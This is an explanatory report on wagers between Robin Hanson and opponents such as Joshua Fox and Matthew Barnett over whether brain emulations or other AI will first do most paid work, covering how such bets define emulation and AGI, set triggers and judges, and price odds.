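# How to define, settle and score long-dated bets on which technology will first drive economic growth

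## The bets on brain emulation against other AI

Economists and AI researchers have been betting for more than a decade on how machines will come to do the work people are now paid to do. Many of the bets concern timing, such as whether economic growth will take off before a given year. Others concern which technology will do that work first. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has bet on software copied from human brains, against opponents who expect artificial intelligence that engineers build by other means. The central example is his wager with Matthew Barnett, who writes and bets on AI and economic growth.

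The sums are small, and the hard part is wording the bets. A bet may take decades to settle, and someone will then have to apply its terms to an economy that neither party had seen when they agreed to the bet.

### Emulations and other AI

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* outlines how to make one by scanning a brain in detail, then running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The owner of one em can train it for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson thought that cheap ems, possible within perhaps a century, would displace humans in most jobs.

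In a talk on the book, Hanson said the scan has to record, in fine spatial and chemical detail, which cells of which type connect to which others. The modellers also need an account of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. With both, they can build a model that responds to any input as the original brain would, without knowing how the brain thinks. The model could hold a conversation and do a job if it were connected to eyes, ears, a mouth and hands.

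Non-emulation AI is any AI that engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. Bettors also call it "de novo", "ordinary" or "AGI-like" AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though there is no agreed test for it.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Hanson gave his main reason when he announced the earliest of these bets on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that some systems, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, contain a great deal of detail that has adapted to the detail of other systems around them. The more of this detail a system has accumulated, the more sense it makes to modify it, or to build a new framework that can take over most of its contents, rather than design a replacement from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricate of these systems, and the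 world economy has in turn adapted to human minds. A machine mind that inherits all this detail should therefore have a strong competitive advantage over one whose makers must invent a substitute for each part.

The argument also assumes that engineers can copy the detail without understanding it. A contributor to a later discussion at Overcoming Bias said that copying works if most of the brain's design lies in the arrangement of a very large number of parts, but there are few types of part, as in a circuit diagram. A few good cell models and one good scan would then be enough. Another reader doubted this, because anyone who knows which shortcuts a simulation can safely take must already understand a fair amount about how the mind works, and can use that understanding in ordinary AI. If so, progress towards emulation also helps ordinary AI.

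Hanson's case also depends on other AI developing slowly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He reasoned that innovation has historically consisted mostly of small improvements. As evidence, he pointed to academic citations, where the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total, and to the performance of the best locomotive from about 1800 onwards, which follows a fairly smooth curve. He thought intelligence also consists of many tools, none of them fully general, so no single discovery would supply it. He also saw little difference between the AI boom of 2019 and earlier ones, when people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations.

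This second half of the case was contestable from the start. In a 2016 critique of the book, the blog Bayesian Investor objected that the experts Hanson relied on disagreed even about whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. Events since 2019 have weakened this half of the case more than the critics did. Language models also complicate the argument about copying. Training them on an enormous body of human writing passes on a good part of the adapted detail that Hanson had in mind, without anyone scanning a brain. That looks much like his own "new framework" that takes over the contents of the old system. Hanson has at times left the matter open. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he named AI as the most likely cause of the next great acceleration in growth, perhaps as emulations but perhaps also "in more alien forms".

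### The Fox bet, 2013

Hanson's first opponent was Joshua Fox, who had followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, since 2005. Fox published the agreement in *Bets on an Extreme Future* in August. The year must have been 2013, because he used the name MIRI, which the institute adopted that year, and described Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as forthcoming.

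Hanson and Fox bet on which kind of AGI will dominate first, once some kind dominates humans. They settle the bet when non-biological general intelligence, at human level or above, routinely controls more computing power, measured in gate operations per second, than ordinary biological humans do. A note in the bet's text gives human brains an equivalent in gate operations, apparently so that brains count on the human side. The parties then compare only the computing power that the machines control. Hanson wins if emulation-based AGI controls more of it, and Fox wins if AGI not closely based on emulations does. The loser owes the value at that time of $3,000 invested in 2013 in funds that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

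Within days they added a paragraph on what "closely based on" an emulation means. It describes a spectrum from a copy of the specific cell connections in one human brain to the general algorithms in the AI journals of the day. Hanson wins if the outcome is nearer the brain-copy end. The bet is void if its terms come to make little sense, but it has no judge and no final date. A reader of Hanson's announcement remarked that the bet depended entirely on mutual good faith, and suspected that the two men had really published it to vouch for each other's honour.

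The odds were even, so each side's break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bettor expects neither gain nor loss, was 50 per cent. Hanson was in effect claiming that emulations had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming first. He added that the main benefit of more people betting would be to discover the odds at which the two sides balance, and he invited others to say what odds they would accept.

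### The open offer of 2016

Three years later, after *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson kept meeting people who were angry with him for studying the wrong scenario. He replied in autumn 2016 in an Overcoming Bias post, *Idea Talkers Clump*. He estimated that other AI received at least a hundred times as much attention as emulation, and he strongly doubted that it was a hundred times as likely. He offered his own bet at ten to one: a taker would pay him $1,000 if emulation-based AI came first, and he would pay the taker $100 if other AI did.

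Hanson breaks even on that offer when the probability *p* of emulations coming first satisfies 1,000*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The offer therefore implies that he put the probability at about 9 per cent or higher. It doesn't show that his confidence had dropped from 50 per cent, because somebody who still thinks emulations more likely than not would also be glad to get ten to one. A critic who really held ordinary AI to be a hundred times as likely should have expected to gain about $89 from accepting the offer.

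Several readers at Overcoming Bias accepted the bet, or nearly accepted it, and then asked about its terms. One asked whether the dollars were adjusted for inflation, how to tell an em from a neural network loosely modelled on the visual cortex, and who would arbitrate. He added that Hanson, who thinks betting makes people clarify things, was being "pretty cavalier about the conditions of this bet". Another offered $10 at a hundred to one if he and Hanson first agreed on what an em is. A third doubted that either technology would arrive in his lifetime and proposed to ask his daughter to inherit the bet.

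Hanson was flexible about the terms. He accepted inflation adjustment or almost any other way of tracking long-term value, and he would let the bet end with a death or pass to the heirs. He had no arbitrators to propose. He thought the difference between an em and a brain-inspired design was clear enough to need little formal definition, but he specified that anything that began as a working simulation of a particular brain remains an em after heavy modification. These exchanges never produced written terms as full as those he had with Fox. The offer did not define "first", which could mean the first working system, the first at human level, or the first to matter to the economy, and those could be decades apart.

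### Attempts to bet on the em economy

In July 2017 Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a related question, how people would regard ems. He predicted that respondents to an extended version of an existing survey about minds would credit articulate fictional robots with capacities such as pleasure and pain. The economist Bryan Caplan, at whom the offer seemed to be aimed, turned it down at Econlib (2017). His most useful objection was that survey answers would predict little about behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He proposed betting on legal facts instead, for example that no country with more than ten million people will give any AI the right to quit its job. They disagreed about how ems would fare but could not find an observable event that both would accept as a test.

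Another negotiation, in the later thread at Overcoming Bias, concerned the economic weight of ems. Hanson proposed a deadline that would fall a set number of doublings of the economy, fewer than ten, after renting an em came to cost about as much as a median human wage. This measures time by economic change, so nine doublings would take 135 years at a doubling time of fifteen years, roughly the current one, but a little over two years if the economy doubled every three months. His counterparty pointed out that the doublings after ems arrive may be slow if ordinary AI has already brought most of the growth, and suggested ten doublings or ten years, whichever is shorter. He also offered a different proposition, that the salaries of all ems together will always stay below 10 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP).

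A reader in the same thread asked why Hanson's estimate had risen from "5% unconditional" to 80 per cent in three years. The two figures may well refer to different events. Ems could be unlikely to arrive within a century but likely to come first if some machine eventually takes over most work.

### The Barnett bet

Hanson's bet with Barnett reportedly comes due when labour force participation in the United States is below 10 per cent. Hanson wins if emulation-like automation is then contributing more to GDP than AGI-like automation, and Barnett wins if it is contributing less. These terms are available only second-hand, and the original exchange, full wording, stake and date have not been found. The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult civilian population that is working or looking for work. It is now well over half, so it would have to fall a long way before the bet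 came due. The choice of statistic fits Hanson's outlook, since he told AI Impacts that he would like people to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress in AI.

Summaries of such bets leave out a lot of detail. LessWrong's *Bets registry*, a list of wagers by forum members, reduces the Fox agreement to a $3,000 stake, tied to the S&P 500, on whether AIs turn out to be "ems or de-novo" when generally intelligent machines come to hold most computing power. It omits the spectrum for judging borderline cases and the clause that cancels the bet. The registry describes its summary as informal and refers readers to the full text. Only a similar one-line summary of the Barnett bet was available for this report, and it may omit the same kind of detail.

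Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates. In a copy of the page from October 2024, the latest found, the pooled estimate from 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance. Fair odds at 3 per cent are about 32 to 1 against him. If the same chance applied to Hanson's 2016 offer, someone who bet against him would expect to gain $67.

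That comparison is loose, because 3 per cent is the chance that Hanson wins under the terms of one bet, and he can fail to win without ordinary AI coming first. Participation might never fall so far, or the parties might cancel. The forecasters also had little reason to work hard on a question that may stay open for the rest of their lives. Still, 3 per cent is so far below even odds that these problems probably don't change which side the forecast favours. The same page lists another of Hanson's bets, that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters gave him a 1 per cent chance of winning that bet, when it had only months to run and anyone could look up the revenue. That forecast is better evidence than the emulation one that he had underrated ordinary AI.

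### The parts of a wager

The reported terms of the Barnett bet, with their gaps, are a convenient guide to what any wager of this kind has to contain.

| Part | What it settles | The Barnett bet as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which machines count as emulations and which as other AI | "Emulation-like" and "AGI-like" automation |
| Trigger | The measurable condition that must hold before anyone decides the bet | US labour force participation below 10 per cent |
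| Attribution rule | How the parties credit an economic outcome to one technology | Whichever kind contributes more to GDP |
| Stake | What the loser pays, and at what odds | Unreported; the Metaculus question has the tag "S&P 500 Index", which hints at a sum linked to shares |
| Judge | Who rules when the parties disagree | Unreported |
| Void clause | The conditions that cancel the bet | Unreported |
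| Deadline | When the bet ends if the trigger never occurs | None reported |

People easily confuse the trigger with the attribution rule. In the discussion under Fox's announcement, a reader took the clause on computing power for the subject of the bet, and the reply was that it only sets when to look. The Fox agreement uses computing power to determine both when to look and who has won. The Barnett bet uses a different quantity for each. Its trigger is an official statistic, which is an advantage because a government agency already publishes it and neither bettor can dispute it much. But no agency publishes the contribution of emulation-like automation to GDP, so the bettors or their judge would have to construct that figure themselves.

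The trigger could also be the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work and not to the owners of capital. It would reflect machines taking over production even if many people kept some kind of job. A growth rate would measure the effect on output directly. Whichever trigger they choose, bettors who care about the type of technology also need an attribution rule, and Hanson's bets differ from most others in having one. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which five people agreed on the social network X in August of that year, is much simpler because its stated condition is a growth figure, so nobody has to work out which kind of machine produced the growth. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Their side wins if real GDP per person in the United States grows by at least 15 per cent within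 a single year, relative to its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The break-even probability for the fast-growth side is 20 per cent.

It also has a date, as do Barnett's own bets on growth. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he and Ted Sanders agreed to look at gross world product (the value of everything produced in the world in a year) and energy use up to the start of 2043. A bet on growth by a certain year ends that year, whether or not the growth happens. A bet on which of two technologies comes first has no such natural end, so Hanson and Fox could leave out a deadline without contradiction. But if neither kind of machine ever takes over, nobody wins and nobody pays.

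## Defining emulation and general AI

Whoever settles one of these bets will have to decide whether the machines doing the work are emulations or general AI. Hanson expected this to be easy, and he was probably right about the machines most people picture, such as a scanned copy of a human brain or a chatbot. Machines that combine features of both are harder to classify, and researchers have already built one on the scale of a fruit fly.

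### What makes a machine an emulation

The rule in the Fox bet depends on where a machine falls on a spectrum that Hanson and Fox drew, from a copy of a brain to an algorithm from a journal. They gave no scale for measuring this resemblance. A machine's wiring could closely resemble a brain's while the way it learned its job is closer to a journal algorithm, and they did not say how to weigh wiring against learning.

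The algorithm end of the line is also tied to a date, because their paragraph refers to the journals of August 2013. Today's language models descend from neural networks already discussed in those journals, so Fox would have a good claim to them. A future kind of AI that was as unlike the algorithms of 2013 as it was unlike a brain would have no clear place on the line. Fox could then cite the opening terms, under which anything not closely based on emulations counts for him, and Hanson could cite the added paragraph, under which the AI counts for whichever end it is closer to. The clause that cancels the bet could cover such a case, but the two men also agreed to tolerate "modest levels of ambiguity".

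Hanson's 2016 rule classifies a machine by its origin, so an em remains an em however much its owners modify it. A judge needs only the machine's history to apply the rule, but the rule covers some strange machines. The reader who had offered Hanson hundred-to-one odds gave the example of an em of a human firefighter. Its owners remove its ability to feel pain, its fear of pain and death, its need for sleep and every interest except firefighting, so it thinks about fires and fights them around the clock. The reader asked whether this was still an em and complained that Hanson never answered.

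The firefighter is plainly an em under the origin rule. Under the Fox line, it depends on how much its owners cut. Most of the copied connections survive if they switch off a few drives, but if they prune for decades until little is left but the skill, the result may look more like a specialised program. Hanson's reasons for expecting ems support the wider origin rule, because the stripped firefighter still has the adapted detail that nobody could have designed.

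Another reader would have conceded the bet if wiring from a sliced or scanned human brain made "any contribution" to human-level AI. This standard would remove most of the doubt, but it would also change the bet, because Hanson would win even if a company only used one scanned circuit to improve its speech recognition.

People who write about emulation for other purposes define it in other ways. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, Max Schons, who led a recent report on the field, says emulation means replicating the architecture that produced the behaviour. He considers language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they reproduce parts of human behaviour, but they process information differently. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* instead defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a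 human" even over long periods. A good enough language model would meet that definition, so Hanson could win with a machine built just as his opponents predicted. Bettors should therefore avoid this definition, though it has the practical merit that a judge can observe how a machine behaves even when its maker keeps its methods secret.

### Hard cases

In 2016 a reader raised the easiest case, image-recognition networks loosely modelled on the visual cortex. These networks develop an organisation somewhat like the cortex's, and researchers can use them to predict the activity of neurons in primates. Despite this resemblance, Hanson's rule excludes them because they contain no scan of anyone's brain.

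A network trained on brain recordings is harder to classify. Suppose engineers record millions of neurons in one volunteer, train an ordinary network to reproduce the recordings, and have it do her job. The network is derived from a particular brain, but nobody has traced the connections between her neurons. Hanson's wording requires a simulation of "the details of a particular human brain", and the two sides could honestly disagree about whether patterns of activity count as such details. On the Fox line, I expect most judges would favour Fox because the method is standard machine learning, even though the network learned from one woman's brain.

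Another reader suggested ignoring the enormous amount of data from a sliced brain and starting with the human genome, which he estimated at 200 megabytes. Engineers would simulate the growth of a brain from the genome and then raise it. The result would have human architecture and perhaps human behaviour, but it would not be a copy of any particular person. Hanson's rule excludes it, but it is much closer to a brain than to an algorithm on the Fox line.

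Hanson's origin rule works least well for systems that combine an em with other AI. For example, an em of a lawyer might rely on a language model for research and drafting. If a firm started with the em and added the language model, the rule makes the whole system a modified em, however large the addition. If the firm started with the language model and added the em, it is hard to call the result an em. The rule could therefore classify two identical systems differently because engineers assembled them in a different order.

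The table gives a plausible verdict on each case under four definitions.

| Machine | Began as a simulation of a particular brain | Nearer to a brain copy than to an algorithm | Has the architecture of a brain | Behaves truly as a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter em without pain, fear or sleep | Yes | Probably | Mostly | No |
| Image network inspired by the visual cortex | No | No | No | No |
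| Network trained on recordings of one brain | Doubtful | Probably not | No | Perhaps |
| Brain grown in simulation from a genome | No | Probably | Yes | Perhaps |
| Em merged with a language model | Depends on which came first | Depends on the shares | In part | Perhaps |
| Language model trained to imitate one person | No | No | No | Perhaps |

Only the image network gets the same answer in every column. Bettors could avoid much of this disagreement with little effort by writing verdicts on about six such cases into the contract. The reader who raised the firefighter case asked for such a verdict before he would commit to his bet.

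The reported wording of the Barnett bet, "emulation-like" and "AGI-like" automation, is looser still and may leave a gap between the categories. If thousands of narrow systems end up doing most of the work, and none is general, they are like neither an em nor an AGI. Hanson's own picture of intelligence as a large collection of tools makes that outcome fairly natural. The Fox bet avoids this gap because Fox wins whenever Hanson doesn't. A reader who negotiated over the 2016 offer likewise described his side as "everything else".

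### Emulation research in 2025 and 2026

Emulation of a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, is probably a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring areas included. According to the Allen Institute, researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly. They also have models of parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They think full emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly could take three to eight years.

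According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle to brain emulation is a lack of good experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. Mapping the connections of one neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and may cost about $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost about $86 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion.

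*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the task of emulation into scanning and "functionalization", which roughly means turning the scan into a working model. The Allen Institute expects that, at human scale, scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. They will probably use machine learning for much of this, so even a human em made by the standard route may contain a good deal of ordinary AI.

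One emulation already shows this kind of mixture. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced a whole-brain emulation of a fruit fly, which controls a simulated body. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how it works. The brain is a map of about 140,000 neurons, each of which adds up the signals from its neighbours and fires when they reach a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world, such as contact with food or dust on the antennae, into currents in particular sensory neurons. For vision, a separate model predicts which visual neurons would respond to the scene and feeds its output into the map. A few output neurons control turning, speed and feeding.

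The scan covered only the brain, so the team could not trace the real motor neurons. Instead, it connected the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*. The simulated neurons cannot change with experience, so the fly forms no long-term memories. Its central wiring is copied, but part of its vision and most of its gait come from elsewhere. Outsiders could not easily check how much the wiring contributes, because when Eon announced the fly, it had published code only for the brain model, which is based on a 2024 paper. It had not released the new part, the link to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

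In 2025, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced a simulated fly whose controller learned by trial and error. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder on how that fly differs from Eon's. Someone who watched only videos of the two flies walking might not know which one was evidence for Hanson's view.

A system can contain a real connectome and owe its performance to something else, which is a good reason to reject an "any contribution" rule. By the autumn of 2026, researchers had released a wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*), and hobbyists were soon posting videos of it playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did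 not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration played the rhythm game Beat Saber but made little use of what it saw, and its developer admitted that it was overtrained on a single song and did not generalise.

Forecasters agree that emulation is unlikely to come first, however the question is worded. A Metaculus page by Aldred (2024) lists a 1 per cent chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI, compared with a 3 per cent chance that Hanson will win his bet with Barnett. The figures date from different times and also describe different events. "Uploading" suggests that a person moves into the machine, which emulation does not require. The uploading question also depends on when AGI arrives, whereas the bet is settled only when most Americans have stopped working.

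### Two tests for general AI

"AGI" causes a different problem. People mostly agree about what sort of thing it is, and disagree about how much of it a machine must have. Metaculus tried to fix the amount in January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defined AGI as a single unified system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

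- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human by conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
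- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means that the system can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, and is not several specialised programs tied together. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had an earlier title that called such a system AGI rather than weakly general.

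By February 2026, AI systems had reportedly passed three of the four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, which credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. But those are three different systems, and the question requires a single one. It will also be hard to prove that a model trained on much of the internet had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A strict judge could keep the question open for years over these details, which seemed minor in 2020, while a lenient one could ignore them.

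A harder question on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money, is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its terms are copied from Metaculus. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it. Given suitable hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4. It must also average 90 per cent on a broad set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve at least 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

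Both questions can be settled by a demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers. The second option lets a company with a commercial interest announce its own success. The question's author and two experts he chooses vote on any dispute.

Critics object that none of this amounts to doing a job. One pointed out in an online discussion that no test on the harder list requires a system to keep memories for long or to act coherently for weeks. A system could pass all four and still be unable to replace a middle manager or a plumber. This is a strong objection to using the questions in a bet about the economy, but a weaker one to using them only to track technical progress. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the question's author will not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Only about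 seven people had traded, for tiny amounts of play money, so the figure is weak evidence.

Leaving the decision to expert opinion doesn't avoid the problem of defining general AI. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to pay out if industry experts agreed in retrospect that somebody had reached it. One trader still relied on the written criteria, betting against it because of the Atari game and the "unified" requirement. Another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

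### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He said he believed the model met the bar for AGI, as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports. Days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term and at best an irrelevant marketing one. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A bet that relied on the developer's word would have been hard to settle, because the company gave no single answer.

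Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. He thought Astra showed real progress in areas such as programming but still fell short of the usual definitions.

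OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The launch results don't come close to settling whether Astra meets that definition. Business Standard lists Astra's scores as 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. These are impressive, but they suggest that Astra would need a lot of supervision at work. They also come from tests, whereas the Charter refers to most of the work in an economy.

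The most disputed number came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which removes that memory so that models from different companies can be compared. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but denied that a perfect score would prove AGI, because the benchmark's closed puzzles aren't open-ended like the real world. A contract that required "at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" would look precise, but the bettors would still have disagreed about which set-up counted.

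Some scholars set the bar much lower than Marcus does. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics at its San Diego campus argue that current language models already count as AGI by reasonable standards. Informed people looking at much the same systems thus disagree about whether AGI has arrived, is arriving or is some way off, so any bet that pays "when AGI exists" could have ended in a dispute this autumn.

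The Barnett bet is less vulnerable to disputes over what counts as AGI. Its reported trigger is labour force participation, so nobody has to decide whether Astra is AGI to know whether the bet is due. By the time nine in ten adults have left the labour force, there will be little doubt that the machines are competent. The term "AGI-like" is then needed only to distinguish one kind of automation from another.

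### Bets with countable terms

The other remedy is to drop the contested words and bet on something people can count. Hanson did this when he bet that GPT revenue would stay below $1 billion. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* opened in August 2020 and resolved "No", so he lost. By the end, 360 forecasters had taken part, and the pooled estimate of his chances was 0.1 per cent. People could have disputed what counted as "the GPT line" and "customer revenue" if the result had been close, but nothing suggests that it was. OpenAI's revenue in 2025, the year after the deadline, was $13.1 billion, according to a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*.

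The result shows that Hanson underrated the commercial prospects of language models. It is weaker evidence about his larger claim that other AI will need generations to replace human workers. A product can earn a billion dollars, a few thousandths of one per cent of a year's American output, while nearly everyone keeps their job. The bet tested whether the models would become a serious business, which was only the nearest-term and smallest part of Hanson's disagreement with his critics.

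Barnett tried something more elaborate with Tamay Besiroglu, another student of AI progress. In April 2022 a post on an online forum claimed a better than 30 per cent chance that AI systems were three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered with seven milestones and bet that at most one would occur. The milestones were:

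- more than 80 per cent in every subject of MMLU, the Hendrycks exam questions;
- more than 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- more than 80 per cent on the competition-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run that used more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent;
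- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds up to the start of 2026, or three to one in their own favour up to the start of 2030. Under their detailed criteria, for example, dish-breaking errors had to stay below 1 per cent, and a video counted only if a viewer could work out how long it took to stack at least ten dishes.

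Two people took the bet, and both proposers conceded early, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Barnett did not think he had strictly lost yet, because the terms required more than 80 per cent in each of MMLU's 57 subjects and he doubted that GPT-4 had achieved this, although it had just averaged 86.4 per cent. He paid because he expected to lose and thought that a win would rest on a technicality. One of the winners accepted on the condition that he could return the money if the world turned out unexpectedly well. The careful wording was hardly needed, because both sides cared more about the bet's intent than its exact terms.

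In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett later wrote that his timelines had been too long, but also that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and had missed that existing trends already suggested he would lose. He came to think that most MATH problems needed little insight, and that a program could pass every APPS test case without being correct. One reader observed that by about 2025 all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but the dishwasher and self-driving car milestones had not.

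The odds did not fit the dispute well either. Anyone who took the 2030 version risked $3,000 to win $1,000, so they had to be more than 75 per cent sure that two milestones would occur. The post that provoked the bet claimed only a 30 per cent chance of something more extreme. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who believed the post should think them much more likely than 30 per cent. Readers replied that an AI could become dangerous without being able to wash dishes. Both points seem fair, so the bet tested an assumption about how benchmark scores relate to danger as much as it tested the timeline.

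Barnett had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. When he conceded, one reader argued that he should now accept the short timeline he had bet against, but he declined. He said that over two years his median date for AI that scores very highly in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for a radical transformation of human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had changed his mind substantially about when that transformation would come, but he still expected it two decades later than the people who won the bet.

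Countable terms can also stop measuring the intended event before the deadline, even if they still give an indisputable result. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which gives Remmelt a break-even probability of 16.67 per cent. The bet defines a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter. A commenter estimated in 2026 that both AI companies had already passed their thresholds for both years. If so, Nvidia's sales alone could not decide the bet, and Remmelt would lose even if the AI market crashed later that year.

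### The cost of a judge's mistakes

Bettors who want to know which technology comes first can't escape into revenue figures, so they have to live with some chance of a wrong ruling. Let *p* be the true chance that emulations come first and *e* the chance that the judge gets it wrong, whichever way the truth lies. The judge can rule for emulation correctly, with probability *p*(1 − *e*), or by mistake after other AI has come first, with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. The chance of a "yes" ruling is therefore

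*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If *p* is 3 per cent, like the Metaculus estimate for Hanson, and *e* is 5 per cent, the chance of a "yes" is 7.7 per cent. Correct rulings account for 2.85 percentage points of that and mistaken ones for 4.85, or nearly two thirds. An error rate of 5 per cent would result if a true hybrid had a 10 per cent chance of arising and the judge then ruled wrongly half the time.

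| Judge's error rate | Chance of a "yes" ruling when *p* is 3% | Share of "yes" rulings that are wrong | Fair odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 32 to 1 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 25% | 24 to 1 |
| 2% | 4.9% | 40% | 19 to 1 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 63% | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 12.4% | 78% | 7 to 1 |

A "yes" ruling is more likely right than wrong only when *p*(1 − *e*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to *p* > *e*, meaning that the event must be more likely than a mistaken ruling. At even odds, mistakes don't affect the price, because when *p* is 50 per cent the chance of a "yes" is 50 per cent at any error rate. The Fox bet is in that sense more robust than the long-odds offer of 2016. For the critic who thinks other AI is a hundred times as likely, an error rate of 5 per cent cuts that offer's expected gain from $89 to about $35.

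Metaculus forecasters predict how a question will resolve, so their estimate of 3 per cent should already allow for mistaken resolutions. Under the formula, when *e* is below one half, the chance of a "yes" is at least *e*, so the estimate makes sense only if they expect an error rate of 3 per cent or less. If they expected 2 per cent, their implied chance that emulations really come first would be only about 1 per cent.

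A judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other, and for a long shot the two kinds have very different effects. If *p* is still 3 per cent, and the judge misses 20 per cent of real emulation wins but wrongly declares a win in only 1 per cent of other cases, the chance of a "yes" is 3.4 per cent, close to the truth. If the two error rates are swapped, it is 22 per cent. Someone who bets on ordinary AI should therefore spend most of the drafting on what cannot count as an emulation.

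## Employment thresholds as triggers

Nobody will have to rule on what counts as an emulation in the Barnett bet until US labour force participation falls below 10 per cent. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports a rate of 61.8 per cent for November 2026. About 143 million of the 170.5 million people now in the labour force would have to leave it for the rate to fall that far. Even teenagers, most of whom are still in education, participate at more than three times the bet's threshold.

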